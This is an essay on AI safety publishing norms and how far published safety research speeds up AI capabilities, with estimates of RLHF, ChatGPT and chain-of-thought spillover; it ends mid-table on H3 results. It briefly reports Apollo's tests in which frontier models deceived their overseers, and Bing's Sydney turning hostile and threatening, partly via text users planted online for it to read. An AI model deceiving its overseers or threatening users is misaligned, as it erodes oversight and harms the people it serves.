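Two organizations that start with similar publishing rules can still end up with very different public records, so the rules alone are a poor measure of how open a group is. MIRI never released the technical details of its closed programme. Apollo has published a good deal of its research, including tests in which frontier models deceived the people overseeing them. Apollo had a practical reason to publish, since it hoped that academics and other labs would use and extend its results.

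Individual researchers were also still arguing about the norm. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion about whether to publish interpretability research, one participant complained that the site rewarded people for being more cautious about capabilities than was reasonable, which suggests that caution still had support there. Another thought interpretability researchers did too little to reach wider audiences, for example by getting papers into conferences. A third supported colleagues who kept their ideas from people working on capabilities, and thought researchers tended to overestimate the benefits of publishing. A year later, Leake was still asking researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether.

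### Changed minds or new people?

Safety researchers as a group could have become more open without anyone changing their mind. Clear changes of mind are hard to find among the best-known people in the debate. Christiano supported sharing in 2023, but he had been publishing ideas about how to build safe AI systems since at least 2015. Hubinger leaned in favour of Cotra's plan, and he had already arranged for his research at MIRI to be public by default.

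Soares may have moved further. In 2018 he defended nondisclosure, but later he had no idea whether a plan to measure and publicize language models' abilities would do harm. However, nobody had asked him about such a plan in 2018, when he was concerned with basic theory. MIRI's turn to public communication in 2023 does not show that its leaders had come to see secrecy as unnecessary.

New arrivals alone could account for a large shift in attitudes. By McAleese's figures, the field grew from 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, so at least 700 of the 1,100 (64%) have arrived since 2022. To illustrate with invented percentages, if 40% of the original 400 and 80% of the 700 newcomers favoured open publication, overall support would rise from 40% to 65% ((160 + 560) / 1,100) without anyone changing their mind.

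AE Studio's sample fits this explanation. In spring 2024, only about 40% of the respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more. At least a quarter had started after ChatGPT's release, so they had no earlier opinion as safety researchers to change.

Many newcomers also brought academic habits. In the 2023 discussion about interpretability, an academic at the University of Melbourne argued that university researchers and their students would publish anyway, and that it was better for them to publish alignment work than capabilities work. The academic wanted the community to recruit them aggressively, and predicted that if this succeeded, LessWrong would have less influence over publishing norms. On this view, publishing became more open partly because the field recruited academics.

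Jobs at frontier labs have a less predictable effect. A lab can use its employees' discoveries without publishing them, so secrecy there prevents less acceleration than it would if an independent researcher kept the same discoveries private. Employees therefore have less safety reason to withhold their work, but the company may have more commercial reason to require secrecy. If labs employ a growing share of safety researchers, company policy could change how openly the field publishes even if the researchers' own opinions stay the same.

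The labs may also influence what their employees choose to study. Two participants in the interpretability discussion guessed at how much, and they disagreed. One suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team felt substantial pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company with capabilities. The other expected that such teams had almost complete freedom to choose their research directions.

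Attitudes to publishing may also have changed because the subject matter of safety research did. AE Studio's respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluation and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theory. MATS, which trains new safety researchers, reported similar preferences among applicants to its summer 2024 programme and prospective mentors. MIRI's secrecy policy had covered its search for new foundations of AI, where one insight might matter a great deal. Researchers testing models already on sale will usually have less reason for secrecy.

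But experimental research is not always safer to publish. Conjecture worried most about techniques that make neural networks train faster, and people discover these through experiments. Apollo also worries about its own tests of dangerous capabilities. A move towards experiments would make publishing safer only if most of the new work measured or inspected models without showing how to improve them.

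Existing data might be enough to separate some of these explanations. If newcomers account for the shift, people who entered the field before ChatGPT should still be more worried about spillover than people who entered after it. AE Studio released its survey data with a tool for filtering the answers, including by experience. Using this tool, one reader found that about 55% of respondents who had published an alignment paper supported a pause in AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not.

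AE Studio reported that its main results, including the disagreement with the two statements about capabilities, held up when it narrowed the sample in various ways. If they also hold up among only people with several years' experience, then veterans and newcomers gave similar answers, and the arrival of new people can't be the whole explanation. But the veterans may not have changed their minds. Most safety researchers were publishing long before ChatGPT, and many may never have thought that a small chance of helping capabilities was reason enough to stop.

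## How much does safety research speed up AI when labs are racing?

Researchers who favour open publication usually argue that safety research barely speeds up AI, so dangerous AI would arrive at almost the same time without it. Christiano gave three reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*: safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to make it more capable, and research has diminishing returns when many people work on it at once. People who make this argument often add that progress depends heavily on computing power, which a paper can't supply, and that rival labs would soon find any useful trick on their own.

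The effects of these premises multiply. If safety researchers are a tenth of the field and each helps capabilities a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher does, they contribute about a hundredth of capabilities progress. Allowing for diminishing returns or rediscovery would lower that figure further.

### What the race changed

Competition did the most to strengthen the premise that others would soon rediscover an unpublished idea. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) attacked that premise three months after ChatGPT came out. It argued that markets find good ideas quickly only when well-informed people compete hard to find them. Machine learning had few researchers at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little market pressure, so a technique that seemed obvious to a safety researcher might not have been obvious to anyone else. This reasonably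 describes the years before ChatGPT, but it gives less reason to worry about publishing since then. If heavy competition makes a field efficient, the labs should now overlook far fewer useful ideas.

Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, getting a language model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Conjecture claimed that a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew about the technique for a few years before it spread, and that this gap slowed progress drastically. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the labs had often discussed the idea and that it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect on timelines. The commenter also doubted that training models to reason this way had added much. That doubt now looks wrong, since labs train their leading models to reason at length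 before answering. But we can't infer from the technique's importance how long the labs would have taken to find it unaided.

The race also brought more people into capabilities research, which should mean more duplicated effort and smaller returns from each extra person. But safety researchers may not have become a smaller share of the field. McAleese estimates that their number nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so their share would have fallen only if the number of capabilities researchers grew even faster.

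Competition between labs did not strengthen the premise that safety researchers aren't trying to advance capabilities, and Christiano thought the main exceptions were cases where they were trying to. In the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he wrote that if safety-minded people had accelerated AI, they had done so almost entirely by getting the field to build bigger models sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. They did this deliberately, not as a by-product of safety research. He was also fairly sympathetic to the view that safety researchers should not rush to build larger models to study their dangers, because the spillover from doing so is much bigger and most of the research could wait until someone else had built them.

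A race can also increase a paper's spillover while reducing its marginal spillover. Racing labs have more engineers ready to try a promising trick, so they will probably adopt it faster. But they would also have found it sooner without the paper.

### Christiano's estimates

In his January 2023 exchange with Hendrycks, Christiano guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because of crowding and the importance of computing power. If 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, he expected them to speed up progress by less than 1%. He called this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn. He also thought people in the safety community often did not know those facts and tended to overestimate the importance of their own research.

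Some illustrative arithmetic, which is not Christiano's own, shows what his two guesses imply together. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the amount of research labour raised to a power *a*. If 10% more labour gives 3% more speed, then

1.1^*a* = 1.03, so *a* = ln 1.03 / ln 1.1 ≈ 0.31

If a field has 100 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, the safety researchers multiply the speed of progress by (1 + 0.1*f*)^0.31, where *f* is how much an average safety researcher contributes to capabilities, as a fraction of what a capabilities researcher contributes. The table shows this multiplier for several values of *f*, and how much sooner the field would reach a level of AI that would otherwise have taken ten years.

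| Help from each safety researcher (*f*) | Gain in speed | Days saved over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 11 |
| about 0.33 | 1% | 36 |
| 1 | 3% | 106 |
| 10 | 24% | 706 |

Christiano's 1% limit therefore holds if a safety researcher helps capabilities less than about a third as much as someone who works on capabilities full-time. (If the 10 safety researchers are part of the 100 people rather than additional to them, the threshold is 0.29.) Most safety work seems to fall well below that. If the race doubled the number of capabilities researchers to 200 and nothing else changed, the gain at *f* = 0.33 would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

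A commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* set out a similar calculation, which also weighed the harm of acceleration against the benefit of the research. It multiplies three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. The commenter put it at 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety.
- B is how much they speed up capabilities if they ignore spillover, compared with working on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10%.
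- C is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The commenter guessed 10.

Multiplying these estimates suggests that spillover cancels between 1% and 10% of the value of safety research. The commenter's final guess was closer to 1%, partly because better computing hardware, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people also shorten timelines. The commenter thought capabilities research accounted for less than 30% of the total shortening.

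B is the same quantity as *f*, and the commenter identified it as the most important disagreement. Many people in the safety community seemed to put it near 100%, or ten times that for good alignment work. If B is 100%, spillover cancels 10% to 100% of the value of safety research. If it is ten times larger, safety research does between one and ten times as much harm as good. The commenter agreed that anyone who believed such figures should treat spillover as a major consideration. These figures are all guesses, and the commenter's reasoning is so similar to Christiano's that the second calculation adds little independent support to the first.

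Diminishing returns also increase the damage caution does. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the remaining 70%. The commenter guessed that this would do at least two to four times as much damage as shrinking every topic by 30%.

Someone could reasonably believe that *f* is high. A participant in the January exchange thought that some of the most valuable ideas in AI came from safety researchers, because they were unusually able to picture AGI and looked for designs more interesting than "stack more layers" (making the same kind of network bigger). Christiano agreed that they had many such ideas but thought most were irrelevant to progress. He thought capabilities researchers had plenty of clever ideas too, and that their persistent mistake was to overvalue these relative to spending more money on bigger models.

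The average can also be the result of a few very large contributions. An *f* of 0.33 could mean that every safety researcher helps capabilities a little, or that 99 out of 100 don't help at all while one helps as much as 33 capabilities researchers. If the second case is closer to the truth, a low estimate for the whole field shouldn't do much to reassure a researcher who suspects that their own result is the exception.

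### Hendrycks's rule

Hendrycks's rule was to keep spillover, meaning measurable gains in general capabilities, to a minimum. By general capabilities he meant broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficient learning. Researchers can check for these gains without knowing how many people work in AI or when a rival would have made the same discovery. He did not offer a competing estimate.

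In image recognition, his measure was accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because models that do better on it also tend to do better on many other tasks. Training a model to resist deliberately misleading images made it more robust but lowered its ImageNet accuracy, so this research passed his test. If this training became the best way to raise accuracy, he expected many capabilities researchers to start working on it, and thought safety researchers should then move to other work.

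The rule can also divide a research topic into parts. Making a model truthful combines three aims:

- accuracy, which means having correct beliefs about the world
- calibration, which means expressing the right amount of confidence
- honesty, which means reporting what the model internally represents as true

Hendrycks counted accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals, so a researcher could work on honesty without helping to build a more knowledgeable system. Christiano objected, as he had about robustness, that progress on honesty would make AI products more valuable. Hendrycks accepted that safer systems were more likely to reach the market but considered this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also thought that worrying about every possible acceleration would rule out too much, because even talking about the dangers of AI might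 attract investment.

Under his rule, researchers can't explain away a benchmark score as easily as they can adjust a guess about *f*. But the rule misses delayed effects. A theory of how networks learn might leave every benchmark unchanged when it is published, then lead someone to a better design two years later. The rule also measures total rather than marginal spillover, so it would count against a paper that raised accuracy with a trick every frontier lab already used. This second problem grows in a race, as labs discover more tricks they don't publish.

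### Do early gains compound?

Conjecture argued that estimates of this kind overlook compounding. Its post graphed AI progress as an exponential curve, alongside a second curve that got a small push early on and reached the level marked as the first lethal AGI much sooner. Conjecture concluded that a slight increase in progress now could bring catastrophe significantly closer.

Rohin Shah, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, replied that the push in the graph was equivalent to between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe, which wasn't small. He thought an effect that large would require a real discovery, something like getting GPT-3's performance from the computing power used for its predecessor, GPT-2. Another reader pointed out that when the higher curve reached AGI, it was about twice as high as the lower one, so the push represented a doubling of progress.

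Shah's more general objection was mathematical. Let *C* be the level of capabilities, and suppose that it grows in proportion to its current level:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

If *C* doubles every 12 months, a discovery that raises it by 1% saves 12 × ln 1.01 / ln 2 ≈ 0.17 months, or about 5 days. The saving is the same whether the discovery comes ten years before AI becomes dangerous or one year before. The curve with the discovery always runs 5 days ahead of the curve without it, even though the vertical gap between them keeps widening, which makes the graph look alarming. Shah advised estimating how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress, and counting that time as the whole acceleration.

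Conjecture answered that the graph was only a reminder that effects compound, and gave another example. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment in AI now, and this compounds at 20% a year, it will be worth far more than $2 billion after ten years. Shah asked why anyone should measure the effect in dollars, and why the discovery should have the same dollar value whenever it came. To see why this matters, suppose total investment is $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year. After ten years the extra $2 billion has become $12.4 billion, but the original $100 billion has become $619 billion, so the extra money is still 2% of the rest. Investment therefore reaches each level about 40 days earlier than it otherwise would, the same lead as at the start.

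Compounding could matter more if progress is faster than exponential. A commenter who had joined OpenAI agreed with Shah about exponential growth but thought that early gains might shorten timelines more under a hyperbolic model, in which

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*²

Here the growth rate rises with capabilities, *C*, which could happen if better AI systems do more of the research. Under this equation, *C* grows without limit as a definite date approaches. The time left before that date is 1/(*kC*), so a 1% increase in *C* always removes about 1% of the remaining time.

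| Time left before the limit | Saved by a 1% gain, hyperbolic growth | Saved by a 1% gain, exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 36 days | 5 days |
| 5 years | 18 days | 5 days |
| 1 year | under 4 days | 5 days |

Under this model, Conjecture is right that early gains save more time than late ones, but Shah's method of counting still works. Ten years before the limit, the rest of the field would need 36 days to make 1% of progress, so a discovery worth 1% saves only those 36 days. The same reasoning holds in any model where the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capabilities. Compounding therefore adds no speedup that Christiano's estimate left out, unless a discovery also changes something besides *C*.

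Safety research could most plausibly raise the growth rate *k* by attracting investment. Conjecture argued that chain-of-thought prompting brought money and attention to the field by making models look more impressive and more useful to customers. With ten years to go under exponential growth, a discovery that permanently raises *k* by 1% saves 36 days, compared with 5 days for one that raises *C* by 1% once. A safety result that brings in new investors might therefore shorten timelines more than one that gives engineers a slightly better method. This is probably less of a worry now than in 2022, because investors are already convinced that AI is promising.

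Progress now may also slow later progress. One commenter, defending the argument about overhangs, thought making AI look a year more advanced might bring dangerous AI only half a year closer, because building products, training people and expanding computing power all take time. If time shortly before dangerous AI arrives is twice as valuable as time now, losing a year now and later regaining half a year would break even. The commenter still thought faster progress was probably harmful by 2023, though less so than it first appears.

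A member of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, had some evidence against that pattern from the group's unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies. If progress followed a trend set by time, it should have slowed after a large advance until the trend caught up. But the size of an advance seemed to have no effect on the later percentage rate of progress. This counts against the idea that slower progress later cancels out early gains, but also against the idea that early gains make later progress faster. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the work included no rigorous statistics, so it is weak evidence on both points.

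### When small effects add up

Conjecture also warned that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution as marginal, the accelerations would quickly add up. But Christiano's estimate of less than 1% was already for the combined effect of a whole field in which nobody worried about spillover.

Dividing that figure among individuals can still be misleading. Suppose the roughly 1,100 safety researchers that McAleese counted in 2025 would together bring dangerous AI 36 days closer over ten years. The average researcher's share would be about 47 minutes, which almost anyone would call negligible, even though the full 36 days might be worth some effort to avoid. But the safety benefit divides in the same way, so the average researcher's share of that is tiny too. The balance of benefit and harm is the same for one average researcher as for all 1,100, unless someone rounds the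 harm down to zero but still counts the benefit.

Adding up individual effects can also underestimate the total when several groups have the same result. Suppose three safety groups discover a trick for training models faster, all of them plan to publish it this month, and the frontier labs would otherwise find it in a year. Each group can truthfully say that its own paper makes no difference, because the other two will publish anyway. But a norm of secrecy could keep all three from publishing, and then the labs wouldn't have the trick for another year.

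The race makes such a norm less valuable. If a racing lab would find the trick in two months instead of a year, the three groups can delay it by two months at most. The norm also has to cover everyone likely to make the discovery, including academics who don't share the community's worries, because a single paper from someone outside it would make the trick public.

Participants in the 2023 LessWrong discussion about publishing interpretability research disagreed about how much publishing norms could achieve. One guessed that such norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%, and thought this might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%, depending on how dangerous one believes AI to be.

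A 10% change is ten times Christiano's 1%. In the illustrative model with 100 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, capabilities labour would have to grow by 36% to speed up progress by 10%. Each safety researcher would then have to contribute, on average, 3.6 times as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. This is hard to believe of typical safety work, but it would be easier to believe if a few results had very large effects, or if the norm also governed many people outside the safety field.

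The participant gave Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, as an example of an outsider with unusual influence. Gwern did not seem to be trying to advance capabilities, but several deep-learning researchers had told the participant that his writing influenced them. Another participant doubted that Gwern accounted for even 0.1% of the variation in capabilities progress, and thought almost no individual had a substantial effect. The first participant replied that almost everyone, including people who work on capabilities, would fall below that threshold, so it was an odd standard for whether someone's influence mattered.

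They disagreed less about the effect of publishing norms than about the effect of individual researchers. The sceptical participant accepted that norms could substantially affect capabilities, but expected them to substantially affect interpretability too, and thought the restrictions under discussion would hold back safety enough to increase the overall risk. That is a better argument for publishing than the claim that one paper can't matter, because it still applies when everyone follows the same policy.

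### Ideas, computing power and AI researchers

The exponent of 0.31 in the illustrative model reflects a view about what limits AI progress. It should be higher if labs mainly lack good ideas, because more researchers would then help more, and lower if labs mainly lack the computing power to test the ideas they have. At an exponent of 0.8, the ten safety researchers would stay below Christiano's 1% limit only if each helped capabilities less than about an eighth as much as a capabilities researcher. At 0.1, each could help as much as a capabilities researcher, and the field would still speed up by slightly less than 1%.

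Christiano's remark that the field overvalued clever ideas relative to spending on bigger models suggests a low exponent. He was describing the years when few organizations were willing to spend heavily on a single model. Once every frontier lab was doing so, safety-minded people could no longer speed up progress much by persuading the field to build bigger models. But we can't infer from his remark whether ideas became more or less important after that. Labs with similar computing power might gain an advantage mainly through better ideas. Ideas would then be worth more to each lab, even if computing power still determined the speed of the whole field.

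AI systems now do part of the research at frontier labs, so a count of human researchers no longer measures the labour available. At *f* = 0.33, the gain in speed from ten safety researchers stays at 1% if AI systems triple the labour of both safety and capabilities researchers, but falls to about 0.3% if they triple only that of capabilities researchers. Abundant AI labour would probably also make computing power a tighter limit, since labs would have more ideas to test but no more hardware to test them on. An ordinary new idea from a safety paper would then be less useful to a lab, though a result that helped it avoid experiments needing a lot of computing power might be more useful.

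Safety researchers are also trying to use AI in their own work, and some want to improve the abilities that would help them most. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* objects that the same weaknesses may be holding back both safety research and AI research in general. Current systems have poor judgement about what to believe, handle messy conceptual questions badly, and are unreliable at tasks where nobody can check the answer. Fixing any of these to help safety research would probably speed up AI research as a whole, leaving less time for safety plans that take years.

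This argument is about what is plausible and doesn't include an estimate of the effect, but it concerns a kind of safety work that Christiano's estimate doesn't cover. A researcher who trains an AI system to reason better about alignment is trying to improve a capability, and if the improvement carries over to other research, *f* could easily be 1 or more.

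## Has published safety research advanced AI capabilities?

Christiano accepted that the facts of a particular case could overturn his estimate of less than 1%. People on both sides of the argument cite the same few cases. OpenAI used RLHF, which its safety researchers had developed, to train ChatGPT. Players of a text adventure game discovered chain-of-thought prompting long before most researchers had heard of it. A team based mainly at Stanford University used Anthropic's interpretability research to design a new kind of language model. To judge any of these cases, we need to know who used the result and how long they would have taken without it.

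### How RLHF reached ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea behind RLHF in 2015. He recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to collect for training AI. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered simulating the human feedback with an algorithm, which would have shown that a practical amount of feedback was enough. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real feedback would be more convincing. In the resulting paper, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred.

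Making the method work well on language models took several more years. An early prototype in 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first language-model project in 2019. The team had to build a lot of its own infrastructure for large models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. The team then published a second paper, which made the method look ready for use in products, and Ryan Lowe led the work that became InstructGPT.

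Christiano started with something so simple for a safety reason. He thought that until somebody had built the basic version of RLHF, researchers would struggle to find out where it fails or to make progress on more ambitious proposals. Those proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also depend on learning from expensive human judgements.

Outsiders quickly saw that the method had uses beyond safety. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post written soon after OpenAI published InstructGPT, recommended the work even to people interested only in capabilities, on the grounds that a model with about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters had performed equally well. That slightly overstates the result. Contractors preferred the small model's answers, but it didn't necessarily know as much as GPT-3 or solve equally hard problems.

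This history makes it harder to argue that someone else would soon have done the same work. If most researchers thought the approach impractical, a rival probably would not have tried it in 2017. Christiano claimed only that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that starting early let safety researchers move on to harder problems sooner. He thought that if the industry had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well.

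### Did ChatGPT succeed because of RLHF?

Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' profits. Habryka was astonished, and argued in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

Christiano replied that OpenAI had greatly improved the underlying model since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT drew so much attention mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to the public and made it easy to use, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples of good conversations. Habryka doubted this because he thought RLHF gave a company much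 finer control over what a chatbot would say, and that controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the biggest problem with those chatbots was their far weaker models.

Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, used about 98% of the computing power and data that went into InstructGPT. Most of the model's abilities came from that stage, and the later stages made them easier to use. This doesn't settle whether safety research advanced capabilities, because a final step that uses little computing power and data can still determine whether people want the product.

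Two models that OpenAI had released allowed a rough test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation, then noticed a large improvement in ChatGPT on the day it came out.

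The comparison has several problems. OpenAI may have trained text-davinci-003 on different data or improved it in other ways, so RLHF might deserve less credit than the difference between the models suggests. But the older model had also learned from human ratings, in a way that some people also call RLHF. The comparison therefore shows the value of one way of using human feedback over another, and leaves out whatever both models gained from feedback. Also, ordinary tests measure how good a model's answers usually are, while a company launching a chatbot has to worry about its worst answers, especially when users try to provoke them.

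Bing's chatbot, often called Sydney after its internal code name, seemed to offer a test of this. Soon after Microsoft launched it in February 2023, users found that it could become hostile and threatening. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence for his side, because Microsoft had apparently used the next best method and produced something he called economically unviable. He predicted that the company would need RLHF to fix it.

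Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early Google chatbot did not, even though they were also trained without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted text online for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation but was sceptical enough to propose a bet. All of this rested on a guess about Microsoft's methods, so it is weak evidence. Calling the chatbot "unviable" was also too strong, since Microsoft kept it running and limited the length of conversations.

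One commenter gave the most plausible reading of both comparisons. They suspected that RLHF only modestly improves a model's good answers but has a larger effect on how often it gives bad ones. If so, Christiano could be right about ordinary performance, and Habryka could be right that RLHF made it easier for a cautious company to launch a product.

### How many weeks did ChatGPT save?

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research across the industry, including inside Google. Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable. Many other things had affected investment, such as Google's decisions and the invention of the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. He thought that if each were credited with an effect this large, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment.

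He later noticed a flaw in his objection. When causes are independent, their variances add up, not their typical effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each typically move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². A $10 billion effect is therefore less extraordinary than it sounds.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing when Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. An extra $10 billion would raise that by 2–5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated and guessed that the major technology companies would together invest around $50 billion. A smaller total would make the $10 billion a larger percentage increase, but would also make it harder to believe that one product had caused it.

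Christiano estimated that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. The illustrative model with the exponent of 0.31 gives a similar result for a one-year increase, between 2 and 5 days, if investment affects progress as research labour does in that model. But the exponent came from Christiano's own guess, so this shows only that his estimates are consistent with each other. Allowing for other effects, he thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI 1–4 weeks closer.

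Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He expected more of the extra money to go directly to AGI, which he guessed would make it three to five times as harmful as other AI investment. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He was especially worried about Google and Microsoft joining it, because he considered them less careful than the existing labs and thought their involvement would make AI harder to regulate. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

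The upper end of Habryka's range, 16 weeks, is hard to reconcile with Christiano's view. Christiano expected that even without ChatGPT, the public would have realized how good language models were by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If so, ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by at most 15 weeks, and should have brought AGI forward by less, since companies also need time to build data centres and train staff. The 16-week figure could be right only if GPT-4 would have made much less of an impression by itself, or if the race did lasting damage that a later start would have avoided.

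These estimates also measure different things:

| Cause | How much closer it brought AGI | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| Release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| Release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | At least 4–8 weeks | Half of Habryka's figure |

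In a later footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. That is a large share of the 1% limit he gave for a whole field of safety researchers. His figure includes his part in training early language models, which was not purely safety research, but it supports the idea that a few people account for most of the spillover.

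### The paper and the product

OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without publishing anything about RLHF, because its own staff had developed the method. Almost all the acceleration that Christiano and Habryka were arguing about came from doing the research inside a frontier lab and then releasing a product. Only the help the papers gave other companies counts against publishing.

Those papers seem to have had little effect on rivals before ChatGPT. Habryka said that no other capabilities lab had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind, which in September 2022 described Sparrow, an unreleased chatbot trained with RLHF. But Irving helped create Sparrow, so here too someone from OpenAI's original team had taken the knowledge to a new employer. By then OpenAI had been publishing on RLHF for five years. If the papers alone had been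 enough to persuade companies to adopt it, more would probably have done so.

Habryka saw this as evidence that nobody else would have developed RLHF soon. He was not persuaded by Christiano's argument that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done something equally good without the earlier work. Schulman also cared about safety, and Habryka thought Schulman might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialize AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

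Habryka's evidence strengthens the case that the research advanced capabilities, but weakens the case that publishing it did. If only people from one small circle were using RLHF, they could have delayed it by not working on it, but readers of their papers were not rushing to copy it. But after ChatGPT, every rival had a reason to catch up and could read how OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. The papers probably saved them some time, though it is hard to say how much, because they also knew by then that the method was worth the effort and could hire people who had used it.

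Starting early may also have benefited safety less than Christiano had hoped. The argument against his work that he found most compelling was that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well with models as capable as GPT-3, and seem to have started working only with later ones. He had expected some of them to show interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could instead have concentrated on approaches that suited small models and waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

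### Did obscurity delay chain-of-thought prompting?

If Conjecture is right that the obscurity of chain-of-thought prompting drastically slowed AI progress, keeping quiet about an idea can delay advances considerably. The case is weaker evidence about safety research itself, since the people who found the technique were mostly experimenting with a new technology for fun.

Gwern's page *NN Inner Monologue* dates the discovery of step-by-step prompting to July 2020. Early users of GPT-3, some of them playing AI Dungeon, noticed that the model failed at simple multiplication but could get the right answer if they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

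Gwern explains the effect with a calculation. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, it solves a five-step problem only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 99% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. Writing out the working makes each step easier, and a small gain in reliability per step can greatly raise the chance of a correct final answer. Small models make too many mistakes at each step to benefit much. Gwern estimates that models start to benefit at around 80 billion parameters, and in 2020 hardly anyone besides OpenAI had a language model that large.

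Conjecture said in the comments under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that several sources had told it people kept the idea from spreading, and it cited Gwern for the story. But according to Gwern's page, GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the idea widely, and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and several academic teams later rediscovered it. An early example was public on LessWrong, in *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, where one participant described nearly giving up several times before finding prompts that worked. The idea seems to have stayed obscure mainly because few people had access to a suitable model and getting it to work took patience.

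In his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the researcher Andy Matuschak counts 19 months between the paper that introduced GPT-3 and the paper that made the technique famous. The technique's obscurity could have delayed progress by roughly that long at most, and the real delay was probably much shorter. For most of that time, few organizations had a model that could use the technique. The labs also needed better training methods and more computing power, and they took more than two years after the second paper to release models trained to reason at great length.

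Still, the delay probably had more than a negligible effect. GPT-3 could already benefit from the technique in 2020, and Gwern writes that by 2023 training models on worked-out reasoning had become standard and produced large gains. Some of that work could presumably have started earlier if more researchers had known about the technique. Matuschak concludes instead that a company may not be able to measure everything a model can do before releasing it, because users can discover new abilities more than a year later.

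### From induction heads to H3

The clearest case of an outside group using published safety research to design a more capable model comes from interpretability. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with all the words before it. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the computation. State space models need less computation on long texts because they carry forward a compact summary of the preceding text instead. In 2022, however, they were still noticeably worse than transformers at language.

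Earlier that year, Anthropic's interpretability team had published research on parts of transformers that it called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will follow it again. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Okafor", an induction head helps the model write "Okafor" the next time it reaches "Mrs". The team argued that induction heads explain most of a transformer's ability to pick up new patterns from the text it is given.

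Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this idea to find out what state space models lacked. They gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, the model had to remember which symbol had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. In the associative-recall task, it read a list of paired letters and numbers, then had to give the number that belonged to one of the letters. They compared two existing state space models with attention and with their own design, H3:

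| Task | Random guessing | Existing state space models | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5% | 7% and 36% | 100% | 100% |
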